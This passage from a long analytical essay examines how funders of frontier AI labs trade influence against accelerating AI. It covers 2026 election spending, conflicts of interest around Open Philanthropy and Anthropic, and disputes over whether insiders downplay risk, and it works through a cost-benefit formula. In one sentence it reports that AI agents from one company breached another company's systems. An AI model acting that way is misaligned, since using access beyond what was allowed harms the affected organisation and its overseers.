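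The Public First result is the most useful for judging what money can do, because one network backed candidates of both parties with the same aim. Nearly all the Democrats won and nearly all the Republicans lost, which the national swing to the Democrats explains better than the network's spending does. The swing also explains much of the perfect score in the last row, since almost all the targets were Republicans. Jon Husted of Ohio was on both groups' lists, so the 11 defeats involved only 10 candidates.

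Super PACs can also inflate their records by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White argues that much of the crypto PACs' power comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that losing close races reduces it. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, to support Darline Graham for Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

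The industry's side did not lack money, since Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. In October, Altman had said AI money in politics was clearly not working. The side that wanted regulation had spent more, about $44 million against $28 million by Gage's figures, but the $44 million includes spending by the groups without lab backing.

The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would pass a strong AI law within months, probably with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. He did not think AI had decided the election. He expected the companies to soften their opposition because they would have to live with a Democratic Congress, and perhaps a Democratic president after 2028. Trump would still have to sign the law. If Hashim is right, voters will have done more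 to change the labs' position than the labs' early funders did, even though most people were voting on other issues.

### When ties close doors

A funder's link to a lab can make officials more suspicious. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for a network of AI advisers in Washington. Most of the attention went to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that paid the salaries of fellows working in congressional offices and federal agencies. Congress has few technical staff, so the offices welcomed the help, and Horizon said it did not tell its fellows what policies to support.

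The critics in Politico's reporting focused on who was paying for the fellows, because of the grant to OpenAI and Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic. The fellows came from a community that worried about catastrophic risk and often favoured licences for powerful models, which might have protected both companies from smaller competitors. The link looked bad whether or not anyone could show that a fellow had done a lab a favour. Without the grant and the shares, the programme would have looked more like an ordinary charity supplying experts.

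Avoiding labs would not have prevented all such stories. Two months later, Politico wrote about congressional fellows funded by Google, Microsoft and other technology companies through a scientific society. Reporters are likely to examine anyone who pays for congressional staff, and they should. But Horizon's critics could also point to a financial motive because of its ties to labs.

Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration show how a lab can become less useful to funders seeking political access. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which many Republicans supported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, a margin too large to credit to any one company. That October David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would suit it. Anthropic had also hired officials who had worked on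 AI for Biden. Their contacts would have been useful a year earlier, but now gave the administration a reason to distrust the company.

The conflict grew much worse in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. OpenAI meanwhile reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

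A philanthropist whose Washington contacts came through Anthropic would have been badly placed that spring, whether or not the refusal was right. Yet officials still dealt with the company later in 2026, when they asked it to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They needed to talk to the company because it controlled the models, but they had no such need to talk to its investors.

### Quiet work and public advocacy

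Supporters of advising officials privately think officials learn more from a private conversation with an expert than from a campaign. A private adviser can admit uncertainty, correct a badly drafted clause before anyone has defended it in public, and talk to both parties. Bertrand and colleagues provide some evidence for this, since both parties listened to the experts they studied. Gage identifies a faction of "pragmatists" who shape the text of AI bills even though they had no super PAC money in the election.

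Much of this work does not require a stake in a lab. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI. The RAND funding was about half the size of the OpenAI grant and has a much clearer link to a government decision. But the reporting brought the same accusations about billionaire influence, and the order lasted less than 15 months.

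Public advocates prefer to make officials answer to voters. They can ask for more than a lab would accept, and their argument doesn't depend on a contact staying in their job. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. That July, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two professors who didn't represent a lab, testified about AI at the same Senate hearing as Amodei. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for much stricter rules than any frontier lab has endorsed. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. No leading lab paused, but the letter brought the idea to a large audience.

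The closest comparison to seeking political access through labs is the work of ControlAI, a British campaign group. Its staff wrote to members of Parliament, usually without an introduction, and had briefed more than 70 of them by May 2025. By that December, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. A signature commits a politician to very little, and Britain had not passed such a law, but the meetings cost little and did not require anyone to invest in a lab. Tallinn has funded both approaches, as he is also one of ControlAI's backers.

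The American election gave advocates more encouragement. Before the vote, the progressive group Guardrails Action warned candidates who rejected safety rules that they would face "active, mobilized opposition", according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). Voters then rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Kleinman (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, titled his response *The pro-human movement is winning*. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, former Trump press secretary Spicer (2026) conceded that his party had lost ground on AI safety and urged it to win the issue back through legislation.

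It is uncertain how much of this concerned the danger that the lab funders feared. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but more people named issues such as corruption and the cost of living. The question also combined AI with data centres. Someone who objects to a noisy data centre next door may have no opinion about superintelligence, and a politician can satisfy that voter by moving the data centre without addressing AI risk.

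Advocacy can also tie a cause to one party. If Democrats pass a strict law and Republicans see it as a Democratic project, the next Republican government may repeal it, much as Trump revoked Biden's order. Public First tried to avoid this by backing candidates from both parties, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Quiet advisers have a better chance of staying on good terms with both parties, although Open Philanthropy's experience in 2023 suggests that they can't count on staying out of public view.

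Hiscott and Hendrycks also report a dispute among safety advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. The choice affects what advocates can ask of governments. An adviser who needs Anthropic's goodwill will find it awkward to call for a law that would halt the company's training. Campaigners who demand such a law can't expect Anthropic's help.

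The two approaches can also undermine each other. In *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire*, Gallagher (2026) argues against letting AI companies fund politics and safety initiatives when they want to shape regulation in their own favour. Guardrails Alliance says it aims to make AI money "politically toxic". If it succeeds, candidates will have reason to refuse Anthropic's money as well as Brockman's. An introduction from any lab, however careful the lab, could then do a funder more harm than good.

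## What the relationship costs the funder's independence

A philanthropist who gives money to an AI company may seem to endorse it, just as a candidate who takes the company's money may. The company may want the philanthropist's endorsement more than the money.

### The price of a board seat

Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board with a $30 million grant, equal to 3% of the up to $1 billion that OpenAI's first donors had pledged. Some people thought this was cheap, but Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, it was giving up the seat for something else, most obviously approval. Anyone who heard about the grant would assume that a leading funder of AI safety saw OpenAI as a safety project. By Hoffman's count, the grant was also larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He recalled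 people on a technology forum calling it a slap in the face for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had received a sixtieth as much.

One reader, a friend of the person who most closely linked the two organisations, doubted that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, because it had famous founders, full funding and all the recruits it wanted. The reader suggested that OpenAI might just have valued Karnofsky's advice, and charged for the seat so that it could politely refuse other organisations. Hoffman thought much of this was probably true, but replied that Karnofsky could have given advice by visiting. If OpenAI also wanted a donation, even a nominal one, it presumably valued his organisation's visible support.

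Another reader pointed out that OpenAI could not yet spend money that had only been pledged, so $30 million might be a large share of its available funds. Hoffman replied that in that case his older objection applied, because the grant would substantially enlarge an organisation he considered dangerous. Otherwise, the grant lent OpenAI a good name.

OpenAI's tax returns support the reader who distrusted the pledges. The grant was worth about a third of the lab's spending in 2017, which is enough to explain the board seat without assuming that Open Philanthropy also traded its approval for it. So Hoffman can't infer such a trade from the low price. His dilemma still holds, though, and a large grant can do both kinds of harm at once. The dilemma shows that the seat had a hidden downside, but not that the downside outweighed the benefits, which Open Philanthropy hoped would include making safety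 research more respectable.

The inference works better for Anthropic. Tallinn has written that its founders could have raised as much in 2021 without him and Moskovitz, perhaps at a better valuation, but did not want venture capitalists' profit motive to shape their early strategy. If he is right, they may have accepted a worse valuation to get particular investors. He also thought it plausible, though unclear, that naming these investors helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. That could matter more than the money, because a few good researchers can greatly speed up a lab.

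Another reader had never heard anyone conclude from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety. A year later, Hoffman was more worried that newcomers would see that Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI and most of the safety groups, notice that none of the groups had criticised OpenAI, and mistake their silence for a consensus.

### The relationships behind the grant

Open Philanthropy disclosed several conflicts of interest when it announced the grant. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff reviewed the announcement before publication.

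These ties mattered because Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers to identify suitable partners. It also discussed the grant with its advisers, and did not say whether Amodei and Christiano had stood aside. It did consult other labs and safety organisations. In an essay quoted in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a LessWrong discussion, Karnofsky named Amodei and two other researchers as close friends and the advisers he had consulted most about AI. He warned that it was risky to rely too heavily on them because they were fairly junior and unrepresentative.

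Open Philanthropy also counted its staff's informal relationships with OpenAI as an advantage because they would make communication easier, and they probably did. A grantmaker can learn things from a housemate that no formal report would mention, but may also find it harder to conclude, three years later, that the housemate's employer has wasted the money. Disclosing the relationship lets outsiders discount the grantmaker's judgement, but a reviewer with no friends at OpenAI could have given them a better one.

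### Donors and watchdogs with a stake

Open Philanthropy owned no shares in OpenAI, so it could not profit from judging the lab too kindly. Moskovitz and Tuna did have a stake in Anthropic, but according to the Associated Press (2026), they transferred it to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. This removes the most obvious motive for bias. But if the nonprofit gives away the proceeds, the amount available for their favourite causes will still depend on Anthropic's share price. A successful campaign to halt Anthropic's training would then leave those causes with less money.

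The conflict can reach organisations that own no shares. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood may have been fair, but OpenAI could point out that Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from a couple who backed OpenAI's rival.

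Such cases will become more common as Anthropic's staff start giving away their wealth. Besides the co-founders' pledge, Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches its 5,300 employees' gifts of shares. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so the largest effects are still to come.

Some of the money has already gone into politics. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) counted $401,250 from employees to campaigns supporting four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener. According to Anthropic (2026), Public First Action may spend the $40 million from the company on public education and policy work but not on influencing elections. Even so, an advocacy group with that much of a lab's money would find it awkward to campaign for a law the lab opposed.

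The organisations that check labs' safety claims have the most delicate position. Anthropic's scaling policy recommends outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the policy's revision in February 2026, noted that many of its employees belong socially to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer could therefore own no shares and still depend on people who do. Transformer found that organisations handle the problem very differently:

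| Organisation | Policy on money from AI companies and their staff |
|---|---|
| METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities | Refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | Accepts money from large labs |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI | No published policy on donations from lab employees |
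| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer | Refuses money from frontier developers and, for now, from their employees |

Transformer discloses a conflict of its own, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a test of whether the donors are weakening oversight. The critic would worry if, within five years, wealth from Anthropic's shares supplied more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that favour binding limits on labs grew more slowly than the rest. Anthropic's founders could easily reach the 40% threshold. If the world now spends $1 billion a year on AI safety, Tallinn's upper guess, they would need to add about $670 million a year, roughly half a percent of their pledge.

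Slow growth among the labs' harshest critics would be harder to interpret. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. A funder with no ties to Anthropic might also have turned her down because it doubted her strategy. But Coefficient Giving has conceded that it provides too large a share of AI safety funding, and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Anthropic's employees are not well placed to do that, because many know the same people and share the same assumptions as Coefficient Giving's staff.

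### Whether people with access understate the danger

Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, argued in 2026 that the pursuit of influence had also damaged public debate. In his view, many people in and around Open Philanthropy and Anthropic played down their fears to look respectable, win allies and have power when it mattered. He called the result a culture of caginess and "soft-pedaling". He still gave about a 55% chance that effective altruists' overall effect on AI risk was good.

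Scott Alexander replied that he had not seen much of this shyness. Karnofsky had put the chance of doom at 50% and written that the world would probably pause AI development if everyone thought as he did. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Neither had said that every strategy except a pause was hopeless, but Alexander thought this was because they did not believe it. He also thought that MIRI's blunt warnings had backfired by persuading the wrong people, including Altman and Musk, that AI would be enormously powerful. Bensinger denies that MIRI sped up AI on balance.

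He also argued that people should be judged by their average public statement, weighted by how visible they try to make it, rather than by their most alarming quotations. Amodei gave his 25% figure on stage because an interviewer asked for it, whereas Anthropic advertises its products constantly. If 100,000 people see one stark warning and a million see each of 20 cheerful product announcements, the warning makes up 0.5% of what the public sees. By this measure, a company can answer honestly whenever anyone asks and still leave most people with the wrong impression. Bensinger's strongest example is that Amodei told lawmakers long-term risks were abstract and distant, although he expected very powerful AI within a few years.

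A commenter who talks regularly to the people who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy thought Bensinger had badly misdescribed them. In the commenter's view, Amodei sounds calm about an AI takeover because he sincerely thinks it unlikely, which is a serious mistake but not a deception. The commenter said that Open Philanthropy's AI staff were more worried, had thought about superintelligence for years, and had never pressed the commenter to tone anything down. Bensinger apologised for wording that seemed to cover all the staff and accepted that many of them held reasonable views. Another participant, who runs a safety organisation, replied that the views of junior staff had made surprisingly little difference to what the leaders did.

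Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, posting as lukeprog, had already answered a similar accusation. He wrote that his own view since 2010 had been that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions, probably everyone dies or loses control of the future. He was less certain once he took other people's opinions into account. He said he differed from Yudkowsky because of how confident he thought anyone could be about poorly understood technology, not because he worried about respectability. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Open Philanthropy's staff had to hide their fears, though few people outside the field would have read his forum post.

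Muehlhauser also posted a list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had criticised frontier labs, though two of the people on it were neither staff nor grantees. The others show that the silence Hoffman feared was never complete, but convenient examples cannot show how many people kept quiet. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, told Muehlhauser that criticising Moskovitz or his foundation could make a grant less likely, even if Open Philanthropy's staff welcomed the criticism. Habryka had lost funding from the foundation himself, so he had direct experience and a grievance.

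The evidence of concealment is thin, and some of it suggests a motive other than gaining access. One participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took seriously the idea that powerful AI could arrive early, but demanded confidentiality. They feared that others would hear only that AI was important and rush to build it. If the memory is accurate, they concealed their views from the public to avoid speeding up AI.

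A report on how quickly AI might take off appeared two months after ChatGPT, and others in the thread disputed a suspicion that Open Philanthropy had held it back. Someone who had worked on the report said the basic model existed by December 2021 and was followed by a year of review and testing. Another participant thought most staff working on AI risk had put the chance of a takeover higher than a colleague's earlier published report did. That would count against the charge that staff were complacent, but it would also mean that outsiders who relied on the earlier report underestimated how worried staff were.

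To settle the argument, researchers would need to compare people's public statements with their private ones from the same time, before and after they became tied to a lab. They would also need a similar group with no such ties, because everyone's views change as AI improves. Suppose the average public estimate of the chance of catastrophe falls from 30% to 20% among people who join or invest in labs, and rises from 30% to 35% among the others. The ties would then seem to account for the 15-point difference. If the first group's private estimates stayed at 30%, Bensinger would be right that these people understate the danger. If their private estimates fell too, they would be sincere, but it would remain unclear whether they had learned something reassuring or talked themselves into believing the risk was lower.

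At least two large investors in Anthropic have kept voicing concerns about AI in public. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times profile of Moskovitz, who was once a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board and has repeatedly worried in public that the company is advancing too fast for society to control. Tallinn wants a halt to training. Owning shares does not keep every investor quiet, but both men can risk offending Anthropic. A small nonprofit with one main donor may be more careful.

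### Refusing to invest

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans and its views on safety, or to personally take part in work that he thought increased the risk of an existential catastrophe. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

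Tallinn's usual defence, that venture capitalists would have provided the money anyway, does not answer these reasons. A getaway driver is still an accomplice even if the robbers could easily have found another. Likewise, shares can bias their owner whether or not somebody else would have bought them. The worry about approval gave Tallinn pause, and he discussed it with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares around the time he invested.

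He drew on functional decision theory when he conceded that critics can fairly judge the policy he shares with similar investors. Under standard causal decision theory, people should consider what their own action will cause. Under functional decision theory, they should choose as if they were settling the result of their reasoning wherever the same reasoning takes place. If two exact copies of a person were deciding in separate rooms whether to cooperate, each would know that the other would make the same choice, even though neither could influence the other.

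Suppose a lab wants $100 million, ten worried investors offer $10 million each, and other investors would supply at most $60 million. If one of the ten withdraws, an outsider replaces the money. If all ten withdraw, the lab is $40 million short. Each investor is right that refusing alone would not reduce the lab's funding, but together they provide $40 million that the lab could not have raised elsewhere.

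Tallinn had cited his refusal as support for the criticism, but Dai did not want to base the criticism on functional decision theory or similar theories. He said he was very confused about how to apply them in practice, and relied mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. His best guess was that human decisions have very little of the logical connection these theories require, because people differ in their attitude to risk, moral views and trust in others, and do not reason by a single clear procedure. The people whose choices match a given person's closely enough might therefore be almost entirely copies of that person in other possible universes.

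Tallinn replied that he used the term loosely and thought that he and Dai plausibly belonged to the same group of decision-makers. Their choices suggest otherwise, since both feared AI and could invest in Anthropic, but only one did. If Dai is right, Tallinn conceded more than he needed to, but Dai's worries about approval, complicity and bias remain.

The ten investors in the example could also solve their problem without any special theory, by talking to one another and agreeing not to invest. Another critic suggested a less drastic step: an investor who goes ahead could first publish any concerns about the company. Engineers considering jobs there could then read them, and might later hold the executives to account. Publishing the concerns would weaken the endorsement but not remove the bias that comes with owning shares, and a lab that wanted the investor's good name might prefer an investor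 who kept quiet.

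## Comparing the gain in influence with the loss of time

A funder who defends a grant by its results has to predict both the gain in influence and the loss of time. To compare the two, the funder has to convert each into a change in the probability of a catastrophe. An investor who refuses a lab's shares because of complicity or bias does not have to predict the investment's effects.

### A formula for the trade

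> net benefit = (chance that the lab is decisive × fall in risk from influence) − (time lost × risk added per unit of time)

| Term | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the lab is decisive | Probability that this lab's choices, and not a rival's, settle how the first dangerous AI turns out | 1 in 5 |
| Fall in risk from influence | Drop in the probability of catastrophe, if the lab is decisive, because its managers listened to the funder | 0.5 percentage points |
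| Time lost | How much sooner dangerous AI arrives, at any lab, because of the funding | Varies |
| Risk added per unit of time | Rise in the probability of catastrophe for each year of preparation lost | 1 point a year |

The half point is an average, so it has to include the chance that the managers ignore the funder. For example, a one-in-ten chance of cutting the risk by five points reduces the risk by half a point on average.

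Suppose also that dangerous AI would arrive in 20 years without the grant, the horizon Open Philanthropy had in mind in 2017. This figure serves only to convert a percentage speed-up into days.

The gain is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 points. A speed-up of 0.1% brings dangerous AI forward by about a week, which loses 0.02 points, so the grant does more good than harm. Bringing it forward by six months loses 0.5 points, five times the gain. The gain and loss are equal when the grant brings dangerous AI forward by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

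### A 0.001% speed-up for 5% more focus

Remmelt (2023), in *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum what the early money for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had achieved. Ryan Greenblatt, who thought safety-minded staff had sped up AI by six months to three years, replied that the OpenAI grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made. Another reader, NickLaing, objected that Greenblatt had left out acceleration, and that even a 0.001% contribution to speeding up the race could make the grant strongly harmful.

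Greenblatt replied that if the grant made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, that would be "an amazingly good trade". NickLaing liked the argument but guessed that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than 5% more focus on alignment would do good, and added that a decent counterargument might change this view.

With the illustrative inputs, both trades are worth making. A speed-up of 0.001% over 20 years is less than two hours, and the gain is 500 times the loss. At 0.1%, the gain is five times the loss. If OpenAI turned out to be decisive, 5% more focus would have to lower the risk by less than 0.1 points for NickLaing to be right. Greenblatt's trade is good as long as that extra focus lowers the risk by more than 0.001 points. Between those two values both are right, because they were judging speed-ups that differ by a factor of 100.

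Neither trade describes the actual grant. Greenblatt himself thought the real speed-up was far more than 0.001%.

The value of the extra focus depends partly on what "5%" means. If a lab puts 5% of its computing power into safety, a 5% increase raises the share to 5.25%, while an increase of five percentage points doubles it to 10%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), provides a model for calculating the difference. The model covers the "takeoff period" between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later AI model less dangerous, with diminishing returns. The main version starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, a deliberately high figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

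In Gan's equations, a lab that raises its safety share from 5% to 5.25% for the whole period, taking the extra only from its customers' share, lowers the risk by about 0.6 points, close to the half point assumed above. If the starting risk were 10%, the same proportional cut in danger would lower it by less than 0.2 points. Doubling the safety share at every lab would lower the risk from 75% to 67.5%, even after the labs responded by racing faster. A funder who could achieve that would be justified in accepting a much larger loss of time.

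### Which input decides the sign

The next table shows the net benefit, in percentage points, of a grant that speeds up AI by a week and of one that speeds it up by six months, with one input changed at a time.

| Input changed | Net benefit if a week is lost | Net benefit if six months are lost | Break-even loss of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.08 | −0.40 | 5 weeks |
| Lab decisive: 1 in 20 | +0.005 | −0.475 | 9 days |
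| Lab decisive: 1 in 2 | +0.23 | −0.25 | 3 months |
| Fall in risk: 0.05 points | −0.01 | −0.49 | 4 days |
| Fall in risk: 5 points | +0.98 | +0.50 | 1 year |
| Lost year adds 0.1 points | +0.098 | +0.05 | 1 year |
| Lost year adds 10 points | −0.10 | −4.90 | 4 days |

The chance that the lab is decisive matters least. Even if the lab were certain to be decisive, the gain would rise only to half a point, just enough to offset the loss of six months. The table leaves out the 20-year horizon because the loss is already in days. If dangerous AI were five years away, a 0.1% speed-up would lose less than two days instead of a week.

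The OpenAI grant did more harm than good if it lost the world more than five weeks, and plausible estimates fall on both sides of that figure. Estimates of the effect on OpenAI itself range from a delay of a few months to a speed-up of about seven months. Suppose OpenAI sped up by seven months, and the field as a whole by only a fifth as much because rivals would soon have found most of the same results. The world then lost six weeks, and the grant was slightly harmful. If OpenAI sped up by half as much, the world lost three weeks and the grant did some good. Nobody knows the loss to within a few weeks, which is the precision a funder would need.

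The harm from losing a year is almost as uncertain. Gan calculates how much one more month of delay during the takeoff period would reduce cumulative hazard (the monthly dangers added up). In the 75% case, the extra month reduces cumulative hazard by 0.083, which lowers risk by about two percentage points. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, it lowers risk by about 1.3 points. In either case, the influence in the example would offset only a day or two of lost time.

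Those estimates apply to months when AI is already doing much of the research and most of the danger lies just ahead. Losing a month in 2017 may have done far less harm, if safety researchers could learn little from the models of that time. The estimates also depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured in units of risk. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), shows how much that productivity matters. In its scenario, a lab has to halve the danger of its final model almost six times to keep the monthly danger under a fixed ceiling. This takes at least 17 months with all the lab's computing power on safety. If the research were half as productive, it would take at least 34 months, but the lab has only 30 before a rival might overtake it.

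Extra time can do harm. If safety research achieved nothing, a delay would only add months of exposure to the powerful models already in use, so a grant that sped up AI would lower the risk.

Losing time can also count as a benefit, depending on whose interests matter morally. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who are alive now. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately would lengthen the average life even if the risk of killing everyone were nearly 97%.

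Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Suppose a launch now carries a 10% risk and a launch next year 9%. If people have an average of 40 years left to live and the death rate is constant, 2.5% of them die each year. So 90% of people survive an immediate launch, and 88.7% (0.91 × 0.975) survive a launch next year. On these assumptions, launching a year sooner is slightly better, so a grant that speeds up the launch by a year would be justified even if the funder gained no influence. However, Bostrom also puts worldwide deaths at 170,000 a day, which is only about 0.8% of the population each year. At that rate, 90.3% survive the later launch, and waiting is slightly better.

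Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom sets future generations aside in his paper, but concern for them is a large part of why most of the funders feared extinction. For many of the inputs he considers, his best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly but then pause briefly before full deployment, which a funder with a board seat could usefully argue for.

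### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds influence constant, but the funders' formal rights at DeepMind and OpenAI lasted only about four years. If influence has a 10% chance of ending each year, its expected value after 20 years is 12% of the original. The gain then falls from 0.1 to 0.012 points, and the break-even loss from five weeks to four days. This understates the gain if the funder's early work still has an effect after the funder's influence ends, as a well-written charter or a good appointment might. But lost preparation does not shrink with time in the same way, so the trade gets worse the further off the danger is.

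The grant's endorsement of the lab may matter more than the money. If the grant caused one-twentieth of the speed-up that Greenblatt credited to staff, the recruits alone brought AI forward by nine days to just under two months. That range includes five weeks, so the effect of the recruits could determine whether the grant was good.

Rival labs can add to either the gain in influence or the loss of time. In Gan's model, where all labs have the same motives, going from two racing labs to three raises the risk from 53% to 75%, and a fourth raises it to 81%. Those increases of 22 and 6 points are far larger than a gain of 0.1 points. They apply to a funder who helps start a new lab, not to one who slightly increases the budget of a lab already racing.

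In the same model, the gain can be much larger than half a point. If one of three labs almost stopped its capabilities research, its rivals would cut theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what a rule binding all three would achieve. A milder promise to use no more than 10% of computing power for capabilities research would lower the risk by seven points. But no funder is known to have persuaded a lab to do anything close to this. And if the prize for leading is small compared with what each lab would keep anyway, slight restraint by one lab makes the others speed up.

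Safety research can also lead developers to take more risks. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, labs race faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* raises the related worry that selfish developers would accept greater risks than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer. If a funder's influence consists mainly of improving these techniques, and faster racing cancels a third of the benefit, the break-even loss of time drops from five weeks to a little over three.

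### Sign uncertainty

A lab's funder can't be fairly sure that a larger grant is better, because if the grant is harmful, doubling it probably makes the harm worse. A donor to a malaria charity can be fairly sure that a larger gift is better, even without knowing whether it will save one life or ten. Tallinn has written that sign uncertainty (not knowing whether a grant helps or harms) "sucks" and that it comes up repeatedly when his fund debates its grants.

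Greaves's *Cluelessness* distinguishes two ways of not knowing the consequences of an action. In simple cluelessness, there is no more reason to expect the unknown consequences to be bad than good, so the possibilities cancel and the person acting can ignore them. For example, holding a door open for a stranger may change who meets whom, and so who is born a century later. Complex cluelessness arises when there are systematic reasons to expect an action to turn out better than the alternative, other systematic reasons to expect it to turn out worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Funding a frontier lab is a good example of complex cluelessness because influence tends to lower the risk and acceleration tends to raise it, so the funder cannot assume that the unknowns cancel.

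One response is to put probabilities on the unknowns anyway and take the average. Suppose a funder is sure of the 0.1-point gain but thinks the time lost will be either a week or six months. The average result is positive only if the chance of losing six months is below one in six. A funder who puts that chance at one in five should therefore refuse, even though the grant would probably do good. Rare large losses weigh heavily in this calculation, and defenders of a grant can easily miss them if they argue only about the most likely case.

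Averaging helps less when people cannot agree on the probabilities. One funder may put the chance of losing six months at 5% and another at 40%, and no record of past grants can show which is closer. Some of this doubt is easy to reduce. Before making a grant, a funder can ask who else has offered money, how many months the lab's current funds will last, and what the lab would cut without the grant. A funder can also try to gain influence at the lab in another way that doesn't speed up its work.

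### Access without financing a lab

Another route can be better than the grant even if it gives less influence than a board seat. With the illustrative inputs, a route that gives half as much influence and does not speed up AI development is worth 0.05 points. That is better than the grant if the grant speeds up development by more than 18 days. If the route gives a tenth of the influence, it is better when the grant speeds up development by more than about 33 days.

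| Route | Access it gives | What it adds to capabilities | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant for safety work only | Regular contact with the safety team | Up to the full amount, if it replaces the lab's own spending | No say over releases |
| Purchase of existing shares | An investor's standing, sometimes votes | A little, through a higher share price and sellers who reinvest | The lab owes the buyer nothing |
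| Votes by public shareholders | Annual meetings and public proposals | Almost nothing | Founders can outvote everyone else |
| Outside testing | Models before their release | A little, if the findings improve the product | The lab sets the terms |
| Access required by law | Documents, models and the power to order changes | Nothing directly | It belongs to officials, who are few |

Restricting a grant to safety work does less than it appears to, because the lab can redirect its own safety money. Suppose a lab plans to spend $10 million of its own on safety and a donor gives it another $10 million restricted to safety. The lab can spend the gift as promised and move its own $10 million to computing, so the result is the same as general support. If the donor gives $30 million, the lab has to do at least $20 million of extra safety work, but it can still free up its own $10 million. The donor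 can insist that the lab maintain its own safety spending, but last year's budget is a poor guide to what a fast-growing lab would have spent this year without the grant.

OpenAI first asked for a safety grant, and nobody knows whether that would also have brought Open Philanthropy a board seat. A safety grant might have brought a good deal of contact, since Tallinn got regular meetings without paying anything.

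A donor can avoid most of the problem by paying researchers outside the labs. OpenAI has funded independent alignment research through a British government research organisation, which already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. A philanthropist who supports such a programme gets to know officials and scientists, and no lab receives money to spend on something else. A lab could still cut its own safety work if it expected outsiders to do it. The larger weakness is that outside researchers often cannot study the newest models in detail unless a lab lets them.

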